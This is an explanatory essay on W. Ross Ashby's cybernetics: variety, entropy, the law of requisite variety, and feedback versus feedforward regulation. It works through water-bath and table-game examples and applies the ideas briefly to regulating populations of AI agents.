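# Requisite variety and error-controlled regulation as a basis for governing unpredictable systems

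## What cybernetics means by regulation

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. It took shape in the 1940s, when the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field. Its central subject is regulation, which means keeping an important quantity within bounds despite disturbances. A healthy body holds its temperature near 37°C in winter and summer. An autopilot keeps an aircraft level in gusty air. A central bank tries to hold inflation near a target. Cyberneticians treated these as versions of one problem and asked what any regulator needs to succeed, whatever it is made of.

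Much of what cybernetics means by regulation comes from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester. He wrote *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) for physiologists, psychologists and sociologists, and assumed no mathematics beyond elementary algebra. He wanted to find the principles behind any attempt to restore a sick organism to normal function. But he defined his terms by how a system behaves, regardless of what it is made of, so they also apply to a thermostat, a brain or an economy. Ashby asks what a machine could do and why it does only some of those things, whereas an engineer might ask what it will do next.

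### The parts of a regulated system

One of Ashby's simplest cases is a water bath, which laboratories use to keep samples warm. Its temperature has to stay between 36°C and 37°C.

The temperature is the *essential variable* (E), the quantity that must stay within a given range. That range is the *acceptable set*, the values that count as success, and somebody fixes it before regulation begins. A *disturbance* (D) is anything that would push the temperature out of that range if nobody acted, such as a cold draught, a top-up of cold water or a cold flask lowered into the bath. The *regulator* (R) is whatever chooses the response, here the thermostat that sets the heater. (Cybernetics uses the word more broadly than everyday speech, where it means a government agency.) The *outcome table* (T) is the rule that gives the outcome for each pair of disturbance and response, and the regulator cannot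 change it. For the bath, the rule is the physics that determines the water's temperature from the amounts of cooling and heating.

Here is a small table for such a bath, with invented numbers.

| Disturbance | Heater low | Heater medium | Heater high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still air | 36.5°C | 37.5°C | 38.5°C |
| Cold draught | 35.5°C | 36.5°C | 37.5°C |
| Cold flask | 34.5°C | 35.5°C | 36.5°C |

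Each disturbance selects a row of the table, and the regulator then selects a column. The temperature where they cross is either in the acceptable set or not. Only one entry in each row is acceptable, and its column differs from row to row, so the thermostat succeeds only if it responds to still air with low heat, to a draught with medium heat and to the flask with high heat. It might detect the draught itself (anticipation) or wait until the water starts to cool (feedback), and the choice has large consequences.

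The idea of an essential variable comes from biology. A mouse chased by a cat can change posture or lose an ear and still survive, but it cannot survive being torn to pieces. Ashby defines the living states of an organism as those in which certain essential variables stay within physiological limits, whatever else changes. The same idea applies to machines. An autopilot has three essential variables (yaw, pitch and roll), and its disturbances include gusts, uneven engine thrust and passengers walking about the cabin. For a payment system, one essential variable would be solvency.

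### Variety, bits and entropy

Ashby compares a regulator with the disturbances it faces by their *variety*, the number of distinguishable states in a set. A coin has a variety of two, and a die has a variety of six. Six tosses of a coin have a variety of 2⁶ = 64 if the order matters.

These products soon become unwieldy, so people usually take the logarithm to base 2 and measure variety in *bits*. A coin then has 1 bit of variety, a die has about 2.58 bits, and six coin tosses have 6 bits, because they have 2⁶ = 64 possible results. On this scale, the varieties of independent things add. A coin and a die together have 12 possible results, or about 1 + 2.58 = 3.58 bits. A set with only one possible state has 0 bits. Twenty bits can distinguish about a million objects, which is why a player of Twenty Questions can do so well with only yes-or-no answers.

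The variety of a system depends partly on which differences an observer can see and chooses to count. Ashby's example is a semaphore with two arms, each with eight positions. Someone standing beside it can distinguish 64 signals, but someone too far away to tell one arm from the other can distinguish only 36.

A plain count treats rare and common states alike. *Entropy* (H), a measure that Ashby took from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, weights each state by its probability. If the states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

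H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as its variety. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, since the result is seldom a surprise. Entropy is highest when all the states are equally likely, when it equals the logarithm of their number. A fair die therefore has an entropy of 2.58 bits, and a loaded one has less.

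In the water bath, three equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 1.58 bits. If the air is still 80% of the time, a draught blows 15% of the time and someone lowers in a cold flask the remaining 5%, the entropy drops to 0.88 bits. The flask will still ruin the samples if the heater has no high setting. Entropy is the right measure for average performance over a long run, but the number of possible disturbances may matter more when a single failure is intolerable.

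### A good regulator blocks variety

Ashby's central idea about regulation is that a good regulator stops variety from passing from the disturbances to the essential variable. He argues for this with the example of a buyer choosing between two water baths, who tests each for a day against similar disturbances. Model A's temperature record rises and falls as heat and cold reach the bath, while Model B's is almost flat. The buyer chooses B because nobody could work out from its record what had happened to the bath that day.

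An air conditioner is another example of a regulator. If it works perfectly, a person inside with the blinds drawn can't tell what the weather is like. It is failing if that person can tell from the warmth of the room that the day is getting hotter.

In the invented table, if the heater sticks on low, the water sits at 36.5°C, 35.5°C or 34.5°C, and anyone who reads the thermometer can tell which disturbance occurred. All of the variety in the disturbances, 1.58 bits if they are equally likely, has reached the essential variable. With a working thermostat, the water stays at 36.5°C whichever disturbance occurs, so zero bits reach it.

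That variety has moved into the heater, which now switches among low, medium and high as the disturbances come and go. The disturbances would therefore show up in the electricity meter's readings, though not in the thermometer's. Ashby similarly describes a fencer who watches the opponent closely. Information about the duel fills the fencer's eyes, nerves and muscles, while blood volume, an essential variable, stays much as it would have been without a duel.

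Ashby puts the fencer at one end of a range and the tortoise at the other. The tortoise's shell reduces the effect of all kinds of bites and blows to almost nothing, without using any information about them. A water bath can have both kinds of protection, an insulated tank and a thermostat, and the better the insulation, the less the thermostat has to do. Active regulation has a strict limit, which Ashby stated as the law of requisite variety.

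Ashby requires the bath's temperature to stay within close limits and those limits to match the desired ones. A bath that stayed at 20°C all day would reveal as little about the draughts as a well-regulated one, but it would be useless if a different temperature were needed.

Ashby takes the regulator's goal as given. In one version of his scheme, he adds a separate controller, which sets the target that the regulator must obey. If the regulator is perfect, the controller can obtain any outcome available in the table, or any sequence of them, regardless of the disturbances. A thermostat can hold a bath just as accurately at a temperature that kills cells as at one that keeps them alive. The mathematics doesn't determine who should set the target or whether the target is good. In public policy these are political questions, and a more capable regulator makes them more pressing because it gives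 more power to whoever answers them.

### AI agents and agent ecosystems

A water bath is easy to regulate because someone can write out its table. Systems whose disturbances nobody can list are harder, and they now include large populations of AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that can independently take actions to pursue complex goals over time, using external tools, with only limited or intermittent human oversight. By this definition, a program that is told to "run this shop" and then orders stock, sets prices and deals with customers for a month is an agent, but a chatbot that answers a question is not.

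Organisations are adopting agents quickly but unevenly. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents at companies with annual revenues above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Adoption has been faster in software development. On GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code, agents drafted more than 40% of new pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Developers on GitHub merged 1.3 billion pull requests of all kinds in the year to the end of September, or about 3.6 million a day.

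Such changes sometimes go live without human review. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey of organisations that run autonomous agents. Of the respondents, 56% already let some changes go live after automated checks alone or were preparing to allow it within a year. The figure in July was 75%, though such a steep fall in one month may partly reflect differences in who responded.

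An *agent ecosystem* is a group of many agents, run by different parties, that act on and respond to one another. One company's purchasing agent might bargain with another's sales agent, while a third firm's agent watches the resulting prices and trades on them. In cybernetic terms, the essential variables might be the solvency of a payment system or the availability of a power grid, and the disturbances include whatever the agents do in combination.

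Prediction becomes difficult when simple rules are combined. Imaginary seller's agent A always prices an item 5% above agent B's price, and agent B always prices it 1% below agent A's. Each rule is harmless on its own, but together they multiply the price by 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04, every round, so that it doubles in 18 rounds. If A's margin were 0.5% instead of 5%, the price would drift downwards. Nobody could learn this from either rule alone.

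Still, anyone who knew both rules could have worked it out. Ashby makes the general point that, at least for the determinate machines he has in mind, an observer who knows how each part responds to every input and exactly how the parts connect can work out the behaviour of the whole, so no new property can "emerge". Surprises come from incomplete knowledge. Ammonia and hydrogen chloride are both gases but together make a solid, which surprises only someone who knew nothing about them except that they were gases.

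An agent ecosystem falls far short of both of Ashby's conditions. First, nobody could test how even one agent responds to every input. At 10 bits a word, a figure Ashby uses in an exercise on English, a 100-word message has a variety of 1,000 bits, or more than 10³⁰⁰ possible messages. Most of those would be gibberish, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to test. Inspecting the agent's design would not supply the missing knowledge, because an agent that runs on a trained language model has no short rule, like "5% above B", that an inspector could read.

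The connections between the agents are no easier to know. A thousand agents can form 499,500 pairs, and their operators can add or drop a connection, or swap in a new model, without telling anyone else.

Tests on a working system help up to a point. Gardhouse and colleagues recount a 2025 trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic then improved the models and the oversight tools and added a second agent as "CEO", and the results got much better in its own offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Models have advanced a good deal since then, but model quality does not explain the contrast, because both offices used the same system. The people it dealt with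 were different, and its success in one office was a poor guide to how it would perform in the other.

Ashby thought that an observer of a very large system must give up trying to know all of it and should look for partial knowledge that is enough for the purpose. An engineer, for example, can build a bridge without accounting for every atom in the girders. Agents are harder to predict than girders because they can change their behavior from one day to the next and respond to one another's offers. It is therefore much less clear what partial knowledge would be enough to regulate a population of them, or whether a regulator could act on it in time.

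## The law of requisite variety

The law of requisite variety sets a lower limit on the number of different responses a regulator needs. If every disturbance needs a different response, a regulator with ten responses cannot handle eleven disturbances, however fast or well designed it is. Ashby proved a general version of this by counting entries in a table. His proof depends on a condition that people often forget when they apply the law.

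### Ashby's table game

Ashby begins with a game that works like the water-bath table. Player D, the disturbance, picks a row. Player R, the regulator, sees D's move and then picks a column. R wins if the letter where the row and column cross is *a*.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also win every time if the target were *b* or *c*, since every row contains all three letters. But R needs all three columns, because no letter appears twice in a column. If R gave the same answer to two of D's moves, the outcomes would differ and at least one would be a loss.

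Ashby's larger table, shown here with its columns in reverse order, also has no repeats within a column, but it gives D nine moves and R only three.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
| 2 | f | e | k |
| 3 | a | k | m |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | q | c |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | d | j |
| 8 | j | p | a |
| 9 | h | n | l |

No letter appears in every row, so R cannot force a single outcome, but it can try to keep the number of different outcomes small. Suppose R takes the *k* in row 1, which is in column α. To get *k* again, R has to switch to column γ in row 2 and to column β in row 3. By row 4, each column's only *k* has been used, so R must accept a new letter. Even in the most favourable table of this shape, one letter can cover at most three rows, so nine rows need at least 9/3 = 3 letters.

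The general proof has the same form. Let there be r disturbances and c responses, and let no outcome appear twice in the same column. Each outcome then appears at most c times in the table. If R's strategy leads to n different outcomes, they can cover at most n × c rows. They must cover all r rows, so n × c is at least r, and n is at least r/c.

This is only a lower bound, and in some tables R cannot reach it. In the nine-by-three table, R can reduce the outcomes to five by choosing *k* in rows 1 to 3, *b* in row 4, *c* in row 5, *h* in rows 6 and 9, and *j* in rows 7 and 8. Four is impossible because no letter appears in more than one of rows 1, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Having enough responses is therefore necessary for success but does not guarantee it.

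The outcomes must also be acceptable. If only *k* is acceptable, R wins in three of the nine rows. More generally, if g outcomes are acceptable, each column contains at most g of them, so each response can deal with at most g disturbances. R then needs at least r/g responses.

The game can represent complicated cases of regulation because a single row can stand for a combination of disturbances. A cyclist has to cope with traffic and gusts of wind at once, so each row would be one combination of the two. For a railway signalman with several trains approaching, Ashby treats the whole pattern of arrivals as one move by D, and the whole pattern of signals and points as one reply by R.

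### The law in bits and entropy

In bits, division becomes subtraction. If V(D), V(R) and V(O) are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, the law is

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

For the nine-by-three table, that gives 3.17 − 1.58 = 1.58 bits (after rounding), or three outcomes. Each extra bit of variety in the responses doubles their number and can at best halve the number of outcomes, which Ashby summarized as "variety can destroy variety".

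Ryan (2008) reverses the inequality in *What is a Systems Approach?*, printing it as V(O) ≤ V(D) − V(R), and infers that a regulator with more variety than the disturbances counters them perfectly. The nine-by-three table is a counterexample to that formula, because R's five outcomes amount to 2.32 bits and the formula allows at most 1.58.

Ashby also proves an entropy version of the law, which uses conditional entropy. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response once the disturbance is known, and it is zero if R always responds to a given disturbance in the same way. In place of the rule against repeats, Ashby assumes that H(E|R) is at least H(D|R), so for someone who knows only the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The derivation takes four steps.

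1. There are two ways to write the joint entropy of D and R, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
2. By the assumption, H(E|R) is no smaller than H(D|R), so H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R).
3. Knowing R can't increase the average uncertainty about E, so H(E|R) ≤ H(E).
4. Therefore H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E), which rearranges to H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

The term H(R|D) measures the variety in R's moves that does not depend on D's moves and so does not lower the floor on the outcome's variety. In the three-by-three game, suppose D's moves are equally likely, so that H(D) is 1.58 bits. If R follows the winning rule, H(R) is also 1.58 bits and H(R|D) is zero, so the floor is zero. If R chooses a column by rolling a die, H(R) is still 1.58 bits, but so is H(R|D), so the floor rises to 1.58 bits and all of D's variety reaches the outcome.

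*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) identifies H(R) − H(R|D) as the mutual information I(R;D) between regulator and disturbance, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The law then becomes H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(R;D). A regulator can therefore reduce uncertainty in the outcome by at most the amount of information its responses carry about the disturbance.

Many real tables repeat outcomes within a column, which makes the bound weaker. In another of Ashby's tables, again with its columns reversed, D has five moves and R has four.

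| D's move | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a | d | b |
| 2 | d | a | d | a |
| 3 | a | a | a | d |
| 4 | b | a | b | d |
| 5 | d | b | a | d |

If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, it can appear up to k × c times in the table, and the same counting argument gives

V(O) ≥ V(D) − log₂ k − V(R).

In entropies, the floor becomes H(D) − K − H(R) when R's response is a fixed function of D. K is the entropy that the table can remove without R's help. Here *a* appears four times under β, so k is 4 and the floor is 5/(4 × 4) outcomes, which rules nothing out because it is less than one. R can get *a* every time by playing β against moves 1 to 4 and γ against move 5. In a physical system, log₂ k measures how much passive protection contributes, such as the tortoise's shell or the water bath's insulation.

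### Noise and correction channels

Ashby ties the law to Theorem 10 in Shannon's theory of communication, which concerns telephone lines and other noisy channels. Suppose a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and flips one in a hundred at random. An observer who can see both ends sends corrections along a second line. The corrections have to identify which digits flipped, and the entropy of that pattern is about 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits a second. Shannon proved that the observer cannot correct all the errors if the second line's *channel capacity*, the most information it can carry in a given time, is lower than this.

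Ashby treats the disturbance as noise and the regulator as the correction channel. The message is constant, with zero entropy, because the regulator's goal is the same outcome every time. A regulator's power to regulate therefore cannot exceed its capacity as a channel.

Ryan calls the law a restatement of Shannon's theorem, while *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* presents it as a generalisation. The two results also differ in practice. Shannon proved that a correction channel with enough capacity can, with suitable coding, remove all but a tiny fraction of the errors. Ashby's law gives no similar guarantee, because the outcome table may not contain the response the regulator needs.

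Information enters the regulator through its senses and leaves through its actions, and whichever has the lower capacity limits how well it can regulate. Suppose that in the three-by-three game R cannot tell move 2 from move 3. R can answer 1 with β and the other two with α, which wins against 1 and 2 but loses against 3. Now suppose that R can distinguish all three moves but cannot use column γ. R again wins against 1 and 2 but has no winning reply to 3. Although the results are the same, R needs better perception to correct the first fault and a working third column to correct the second.

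One of Ashby's exercises applies the law to an insect's optic nerve, which has a hundred fibres that each carry 20 bits a second. The insect faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second. The dangers supply at most 10 bits a second and the nerve can carry 2,000, so the nerve has enough capacity. The insect might still die if it has no suitable way to escape.

A ship's bridge has a telegraph that can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds, and a wheel that can take one of fifty positions every second. Together they can transmit about 0.6 + 5.6 = 6.3 bits a second (after rounding). Experience shows that these controls are normally enough, so Ashby uses the law to infer that the gusts, traffic and shoals a ship meets do not normally require a greater variety of responses per second than the controls can transmit.

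*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists requisite variety among four conditions for being in control. In its account, variety includes the range of possible actions, how often a system can intervene, and whether its decision-making will use all the power it has. A fire brigade with twenty engines has less variety if a rule forbids it from sending out more than one.

The channel view also explains why higher animals have sensitive skins and an instinct to explore, which Ashby describes as an apparent paradox because survival depends on keeping variety out. He answers that variety does harm when it reaches the essential variables, but the regulator can use the variety it receives as information to block the rest. Curiosity gives the regulator more of this useful information.

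### Ashby's general

One of Ashby's exercises concerns a general who faces an army of ten divisions. Each division can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, for a total of 10 million. The general receives intelligence through ten signallers, each of whom can transmit 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, in a code with 2 bits per letter. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day.

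| Channel | Capacity in bits per day | Share of the enemy's 10,000,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ten signallers | 10 × 60 × 480 × 2 = 576,000 | 5.76% |
| Spoken orders | 500 × 720 = 360,000 | 3.6% |

Neither channel has enough capacity. Even if the general knew everything about the enemy, the orders could counter only 3.6% of the disturbance. Countering all of it would take 333 hours of dictation a day. More signallers would not raise the limit on orders, and even if dictation were instantaneous, the signallers could report only 5.76% of what the enemy did.

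Because these percentages are of bits, they make the general's position look better than it is. At least 9.64 million bits go unanswered each day. Each bit doubles the number of possibilities, so at least 2⁹⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ outcomes remain open, and the general cannot control which of them occurs.

But the calculation makes the doubtful assumption that every difference in what the enemy does calls for a different order. At 2 bits a letter, a million bits would fill a daily report of 500,000 letters on each division, about the length of a novel. The general might be able to ignore much of it safely. If only 3% of the enemy's variety called for different orders, both channels could carry the necessary 300,000 bits a day, provided that the signallers could tell which 3% to send.

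Real generals also leave many decisions to their officers. Ashby allows for such help. Under the law, a regulator can supplement its capacity from other sources, although it cannot magnify that capacity directly.

### How many responses are enough?

It does not follow from Ashby's proof that a controller needs as many states as the system it controls, though people often state the law this way. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) gives a version of this rule, in which a system with ten states needs a controller with enough variety to respond to each of the ten. It then extends the rule to complexity, so that the controller must be at least as complex as what it controls, which does not follow from the proof either. *Requisite Variety and the Difference that Makes a Difference*, which introduces a reprint of a later paper by Ashby, says that many references to the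 law distort what he wrote.

Principia Cybernetica Web's glossary entry *Law of Requisite Variety* gives two versions of the law. Cybernetician Stuart Umpleby's version compares the regulator's variety with that of the system it regulates. Klaus Krippendorff's compares it with the variety of disturbances entering the system through its inputs, which is much closer to Ashby's own version. The difference matters because a system can have millions of internal states and still face only a few important disturbances.

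Even Krippendorff's version is too strong if several disturbances can share a response. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* acknowledges that the rule "does not hold in general" because the rule leaves out buffering, the passive reduction that Ashby's K measures. The article's example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in an environment that varies in many ways.

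Ryan makes the necessary repair in how disturbances are counted. Two disturbances that the same response can counter count as one. He adds in a footnote that the law depends heavily on this way of counting, and that real applications are valid only if they use it.

A response handles a disturbance if the resulting outcome is in the acceptable set. A set of responses *covers* the disturbances if at least one response in the set handles each disturbance. The number of responses a regulator needs is the size of the smallest covering set. A regulator with that set will always succeed if it can tell which response is right, but one with fewer responses will fail against at least one disturbance. In Ashby's five-by-four table with *a* as the target, the smallest covering set is β and γ, so two responses are enough for five disturbances. If disturbance 5 never occurred, β alone would be enough.

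The number of settings a regulator needs depends heavily on the acceptable set. In the invented water-bath table, the thermostat needed all three heater settings to keep the temperature between 36°C and 37°C. With the same bath, disturbances and heater, two settings would be enough if the samples could tolerate 35°C to 37°C, because low heat would work for both still air and a draught, and medium heat would work for the cold flask. If the samples could tolerate 35°C to 38°C, medium heat would work in every case and the bath would need no thermostat.

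Ashby gives the example of a butler who expects one guest but does not know which of three it will be. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B, so those two drinks are enough for all three possible guests and the whisky is not needed. If the cellar held whisky, rum and vodka instead, the butler would still have as many drinks as there are possible guests, but none of the drinks would suit any of them.

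One response can sometimes cover thousands of disturbances. Suppose a house's wiring can overload or short-circuit in 5,000 distinguishable ways, from too many heaters on one socket to a nail through a cable, which is 12.3 bits of variety. A circuit breaker has two responses, leaving the power on or cutting it, which is 1 bit. If the only aim is to prevent a fire, cutting the power works against all 5,000 faults. This does not break the law, because the same outcome, a safe house without power, appears 5,000 times in one column. If an acceptable outcome also required the freezer to stay cold, cutting the power would not be enough. Somebody would have to find the fault and choose the right repair, and the number of responses needed would rise sharply.

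A bare count of responses also ignores their strength. A heater with a thousand settings between 0 and 5 watts has plenty of variety but will not warm a large bath. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) argues that good control in a complex environment depends on scale as well as variety, and *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) calls for a version of the law in which larger changes meet larger responses. A list of the disturbances each response can handle already accounts for strength, because a disturbance is listed under a response only if that response is strong enough to keep the outcome acceptable.

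### Is the law a tautology?

*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls Ashby's concept "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology". Dewhurst adds that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss options when they design controllers.

Ashby says that the law of requisite variety "owes nothing to experiment" and that no new device or electronic circuit could overthrow it, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a rectangular table. He compares it with the "theorem" that four objects can form a square and three cannot.

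If the law is a theorem, though, no phenomenon can contradict it. In an apparent counterexample, such as the bacterium, either the theorem's conditions do not hold or somebody has used the popular version of the law. Dewhurst's practical warning is still valid, because an engineer who believes that five disturbances always need five responses might add controls to a water bath when better insulation would be cheaper.

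Ashby concedes that the law is trite in simple cases. A press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in distance and exposure obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings. He argues that the law becomes useful in systems too large for intuition, and his exercises support this. Few people would guess that the general's orders could match only 3.6% of the enemy's variety, or that 6.3 bits a second is enough to steer a ship.

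Ashby's boldest application of the law is to Hitler, whose control over Germany people commonly described as total. He says that, by the law, Hitler's power of regulation amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He adds that the future must test whether this is true. This doesn't contradict his earlier statement that the law needs no experiments, because the theorem alone does not yield a figure for Hitler. That also requires facts about how much one person can take in and send out, how many different responses the events in Germany demanded, and whether the officials who carried out his wishes count as part of the regulator. The law shows which facts matter, but the facts themselves are open to dispute and evidence.

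### Does variety depend on the observer?

Another objection is that variety depends on the observer and is not a property of the system. Someone watching Ashby's semaphore from far away can distinguish fewer signals than someone close to it. If people can raise or lower the variety of the disturbances at will by drawing finer or coarser distinctions, the law might seem to have no definite content.

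Finer distinctions between disturbances do no harm if the effects are identical. Suppose an observer of the water bath splits the cold draught into one from the north window and one from the south window, with the same effect on the water. The table gains a row, but the new row is a copy of the old one, so any response that covers one draught covers the other. If the observer splits every disturbance into m versions with identical effects, the number of rows and the number of times each outcome appears in a column both grow by a factor of m. In the bound r/(k × c), r and k therefore grow by the same factor, so the bound does not change, and neither does the size of the smallest covering set.

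Coarse distinctions can lump together disturbances that need different responses. An observer who recorded only "something cold happened" would put the draught and the flask in the same row. Medium heat would then give 36.5°C on some days and 35.5°C on others, a sign that the table is wrong. When a table appears noisy in this way, Ashby advises redrawing the boundaries so that the disturbance includes whatever causes the variation. He points out that this does not remove the problem, since the regulator still needs a more complex rule to handle the extra distinctions.

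The observer's choices therefore matter less than the objection suggests, once somebody has fixed the acceptable set and the available responses. The harder problem is that an observer can't find the smallest covering set without knowing what the disturbances are and what each response would do about them, and nobody can list all the disturbances in an agent ecosystem. The observer can still work backwards, as with the ship. If a regulator of known capacity has kept the outcome acceptable for years, the disturbances of those years required no more different responses than it could supply. The next change in the system may require more.

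## Correcting errors and anticipating causes

In Ashby's table game, R always sees D's move before choosing a column, but many real regulators can't see a disturbance coming. The thermostat in a water bath, for example, can respond to a cold flask only once the water has begun to cool. The law of requisite variety covers both situations, but how information reaches the regulator affects how well regulation can work and how much the designer has to know.

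### Three ways to protect an essential variable

Principia Cybernetica's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward*, by Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), distinguishes three methods and illustrates them with a heated room.

*Buffering* is passive protection, like the tortoise's shell or the water bath's insulation. Shock absorbers buffer a car, and a reservoir buffers a water supply when rainfall varies. But a buffer can only damp fluctuations, so no amount of insulation can by itself keep a room warmer than the average temperature outside.

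*Cause-controlled regulation*, which engineers call feedforward, acts on information about the disturbance before the outcome changes. A sensor outside the house could detect a cold front and start the heating before the room cools.

*Error-controlled regulation*, or feedback, acts on the deviation itself. An ordinary thermostat measures the indoor temperature and turns on the heating when it falls too low.

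| Method | Path of the information | In a heated room |
|---|---|---|
| Buffering | None, as there is no regulator | Thick walls slow the loss of heat |
| Cause control | Disturbance → regulator → outcome | An outdoor sensor starts the heating when the weather turns |
| Error control | Disturbance → outcome → regulator → outcome | An indoor thermometer starts the heating when the room cools |

Cause-controlled regulation does not always need a sensor. *Overview of the Field*, a survey of control engineering, describes feedforward as action based on plans. For example, a timer that starts the heating at six every morning relies on a forecast that nights are cold.

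The same device can count as correcting errors or anticipating them, depending on which variable is treated as essential. Ashby describes a gas-heated incubator with a capsule that swells as the air warms and so reduces the flame. If the essential variable is the air temperature, this is error control. If it is the temperature of the eggs, which warm up later than the air, this is anticipatory control, because the capsule reacts before the eggs are harmed.

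Animals use both methods. *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) gives the example of a cow. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, which is error control. But when ice-cold air is blown past the cow, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without falling first. The skin senses the cold and the nervous system responds before the blood can cool, so the error-controlled reflex is only a reserve.

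Some bodily regulation has no such early warning. People who move to high altitudes gradually develop more red blood cells, and Ashby points out that the lack of oxygen itself triggers this change. The body gets no information from the decision to move.

Anticipation works only if the response arrives before the disturbance takes effect. A mouse that sees a cat early enough can reach its hole before the cat strikes. Ashby thought that many features of animals and economies serve to gain time to respond. Myelin sheaths speed up nerve signals, a sense of smell detects things at a distance, and a cable to a port lets people prepare for a ship carrying perishable cargo.

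### Why error control cannot be perfect

Ashby found that a purely error-controlled regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes, however well it is designed. He says this is easy to show and omits the formal proof, which takes only a few lines.

As in the law of requisite variety, assume that no outcome appears twice in the same column of the table. Let the response depend only on the outcome, so that outcome e always produces the response f(e). Suppose that two different disturbances, d₁ and d₂, both end in e. The response is f(e) each time, so e must appear in column f(e) in both row d₁ and row d₂, which contradicts the assumption. Each outcome can therefore come from only one disturbance, so there are at least as many outcomes as disturbances.

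The three-by-three game shows the effect. Suppose R can no longer see D's move and follows the rule "α for *a*, β for *b*, γ for *c*". If D plays 1, the game can settle only at *c*, because R responds to *c* with γ, and γ gives *c* in row 1. Move 2 can settle only at *a* and move 3 only at *b*, so D's three moves lead to three outcomes. Other rules do no better, and under some of them the game never settles, because R's response to each outcome changes it. If R sees D's move first, it can get *a* every time.

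Ashby also argues informally that the steadier an error-controlled regulator holds the essential variable, the less information it gets about the disturbance, because that information reaches it through the same variable. If it held the variable perfectly constant, it would get no information about the disturbance.

A good error-controlled regulator has only a small error to work from, but a small signal can still carry the information it needs. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) analyses a control loop in which the regulator's output correlates with a disturbance, although the disturbance's influence must travel almost all the way round the loop to reach that output. The regulator has amplified a small error into a large response. An investigator can use this correlation to find hidden regulators. If a disturbance should move a variable but the variable barely moves, the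 investigator looks for something else that varies in a way that cancels the disturbance's effect. In the water bath, this variation would show on the electricity meter. The test works only for disturbances that the regulator is strong and fast enough to handle.

### As many outcomes, but smaller ones

The impossibility proof treats all differences between outcomes alike, so a bath a tenth of a degree too cold counts as much as one ten degrees too cold. For most purposes, the size of the error matters far more than the number of possible errors.

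Suppose a thermostat adds heat in proportion to the error, with a *gain* of 9, meaning that it produces nine degrees of warming for each degree by which the water is too cold. A disturbance then arrives that would cool the water by 10 degrees if nobody acted. The water settles at an error e where the cooling, less the correction, equals the error that remains:

e = 10 − 9e, so e = 1.

In general, a disturbance of size d leaves an error of d/(1 + g), where g is the gain. With a gain of 9, disturbances of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 degrees leave errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 degree. There are still five outcomes for five disturbances, as the proof requires, and anyone with a good enough thermometer could tell which disturbance had occurred. But each error is a tenth of what it would have been without the thermostat. If the samples can tolerate water one degree too cold, the thermostat succeeds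 every time.

Ashby uses thirst to make the same point, that small errors provide the information needed to prevent large ones. A land animal can pass through many degrees of dehydration before it dies, and reversing the process halfway saves its life, although the animal still suffers discomfort.

The law of requisite variety still applies. The heater has to supply nine degrees of warming to hold the error to one degree. If it can supply only five, the error will be five degrees, whatever the gain.

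Raising the gain shrinks the error further, to a tenth of a degree at a gain of 99. But *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists two drawbacks of feedback: it can make a system unstable, and it feeds measurement noise into the system. The instability comes largely from delay. Even without delay, error control can at best make a bath almost as accurate as its thermometer. If the thermometer reads half a degree too high, a thermostat with a gain of 9 will leave the water 0.45 degrees colder than it otherwise would, and one with a gain of 99 will leave it 0.495 degrees colder.

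### How error control uses regularity

Many thermostats and autopilots have some memory, which can let them regulate more accurately than the proof seems to allow. Suppose a regulator keeps adjusting its last response by the error it has just observed until the error is zero. If the disturbance is constant, the regulator will bring the outcome exactly back to the target. The proof does not apply to this final state because the regulator's response no longer depends only on the current outcome.

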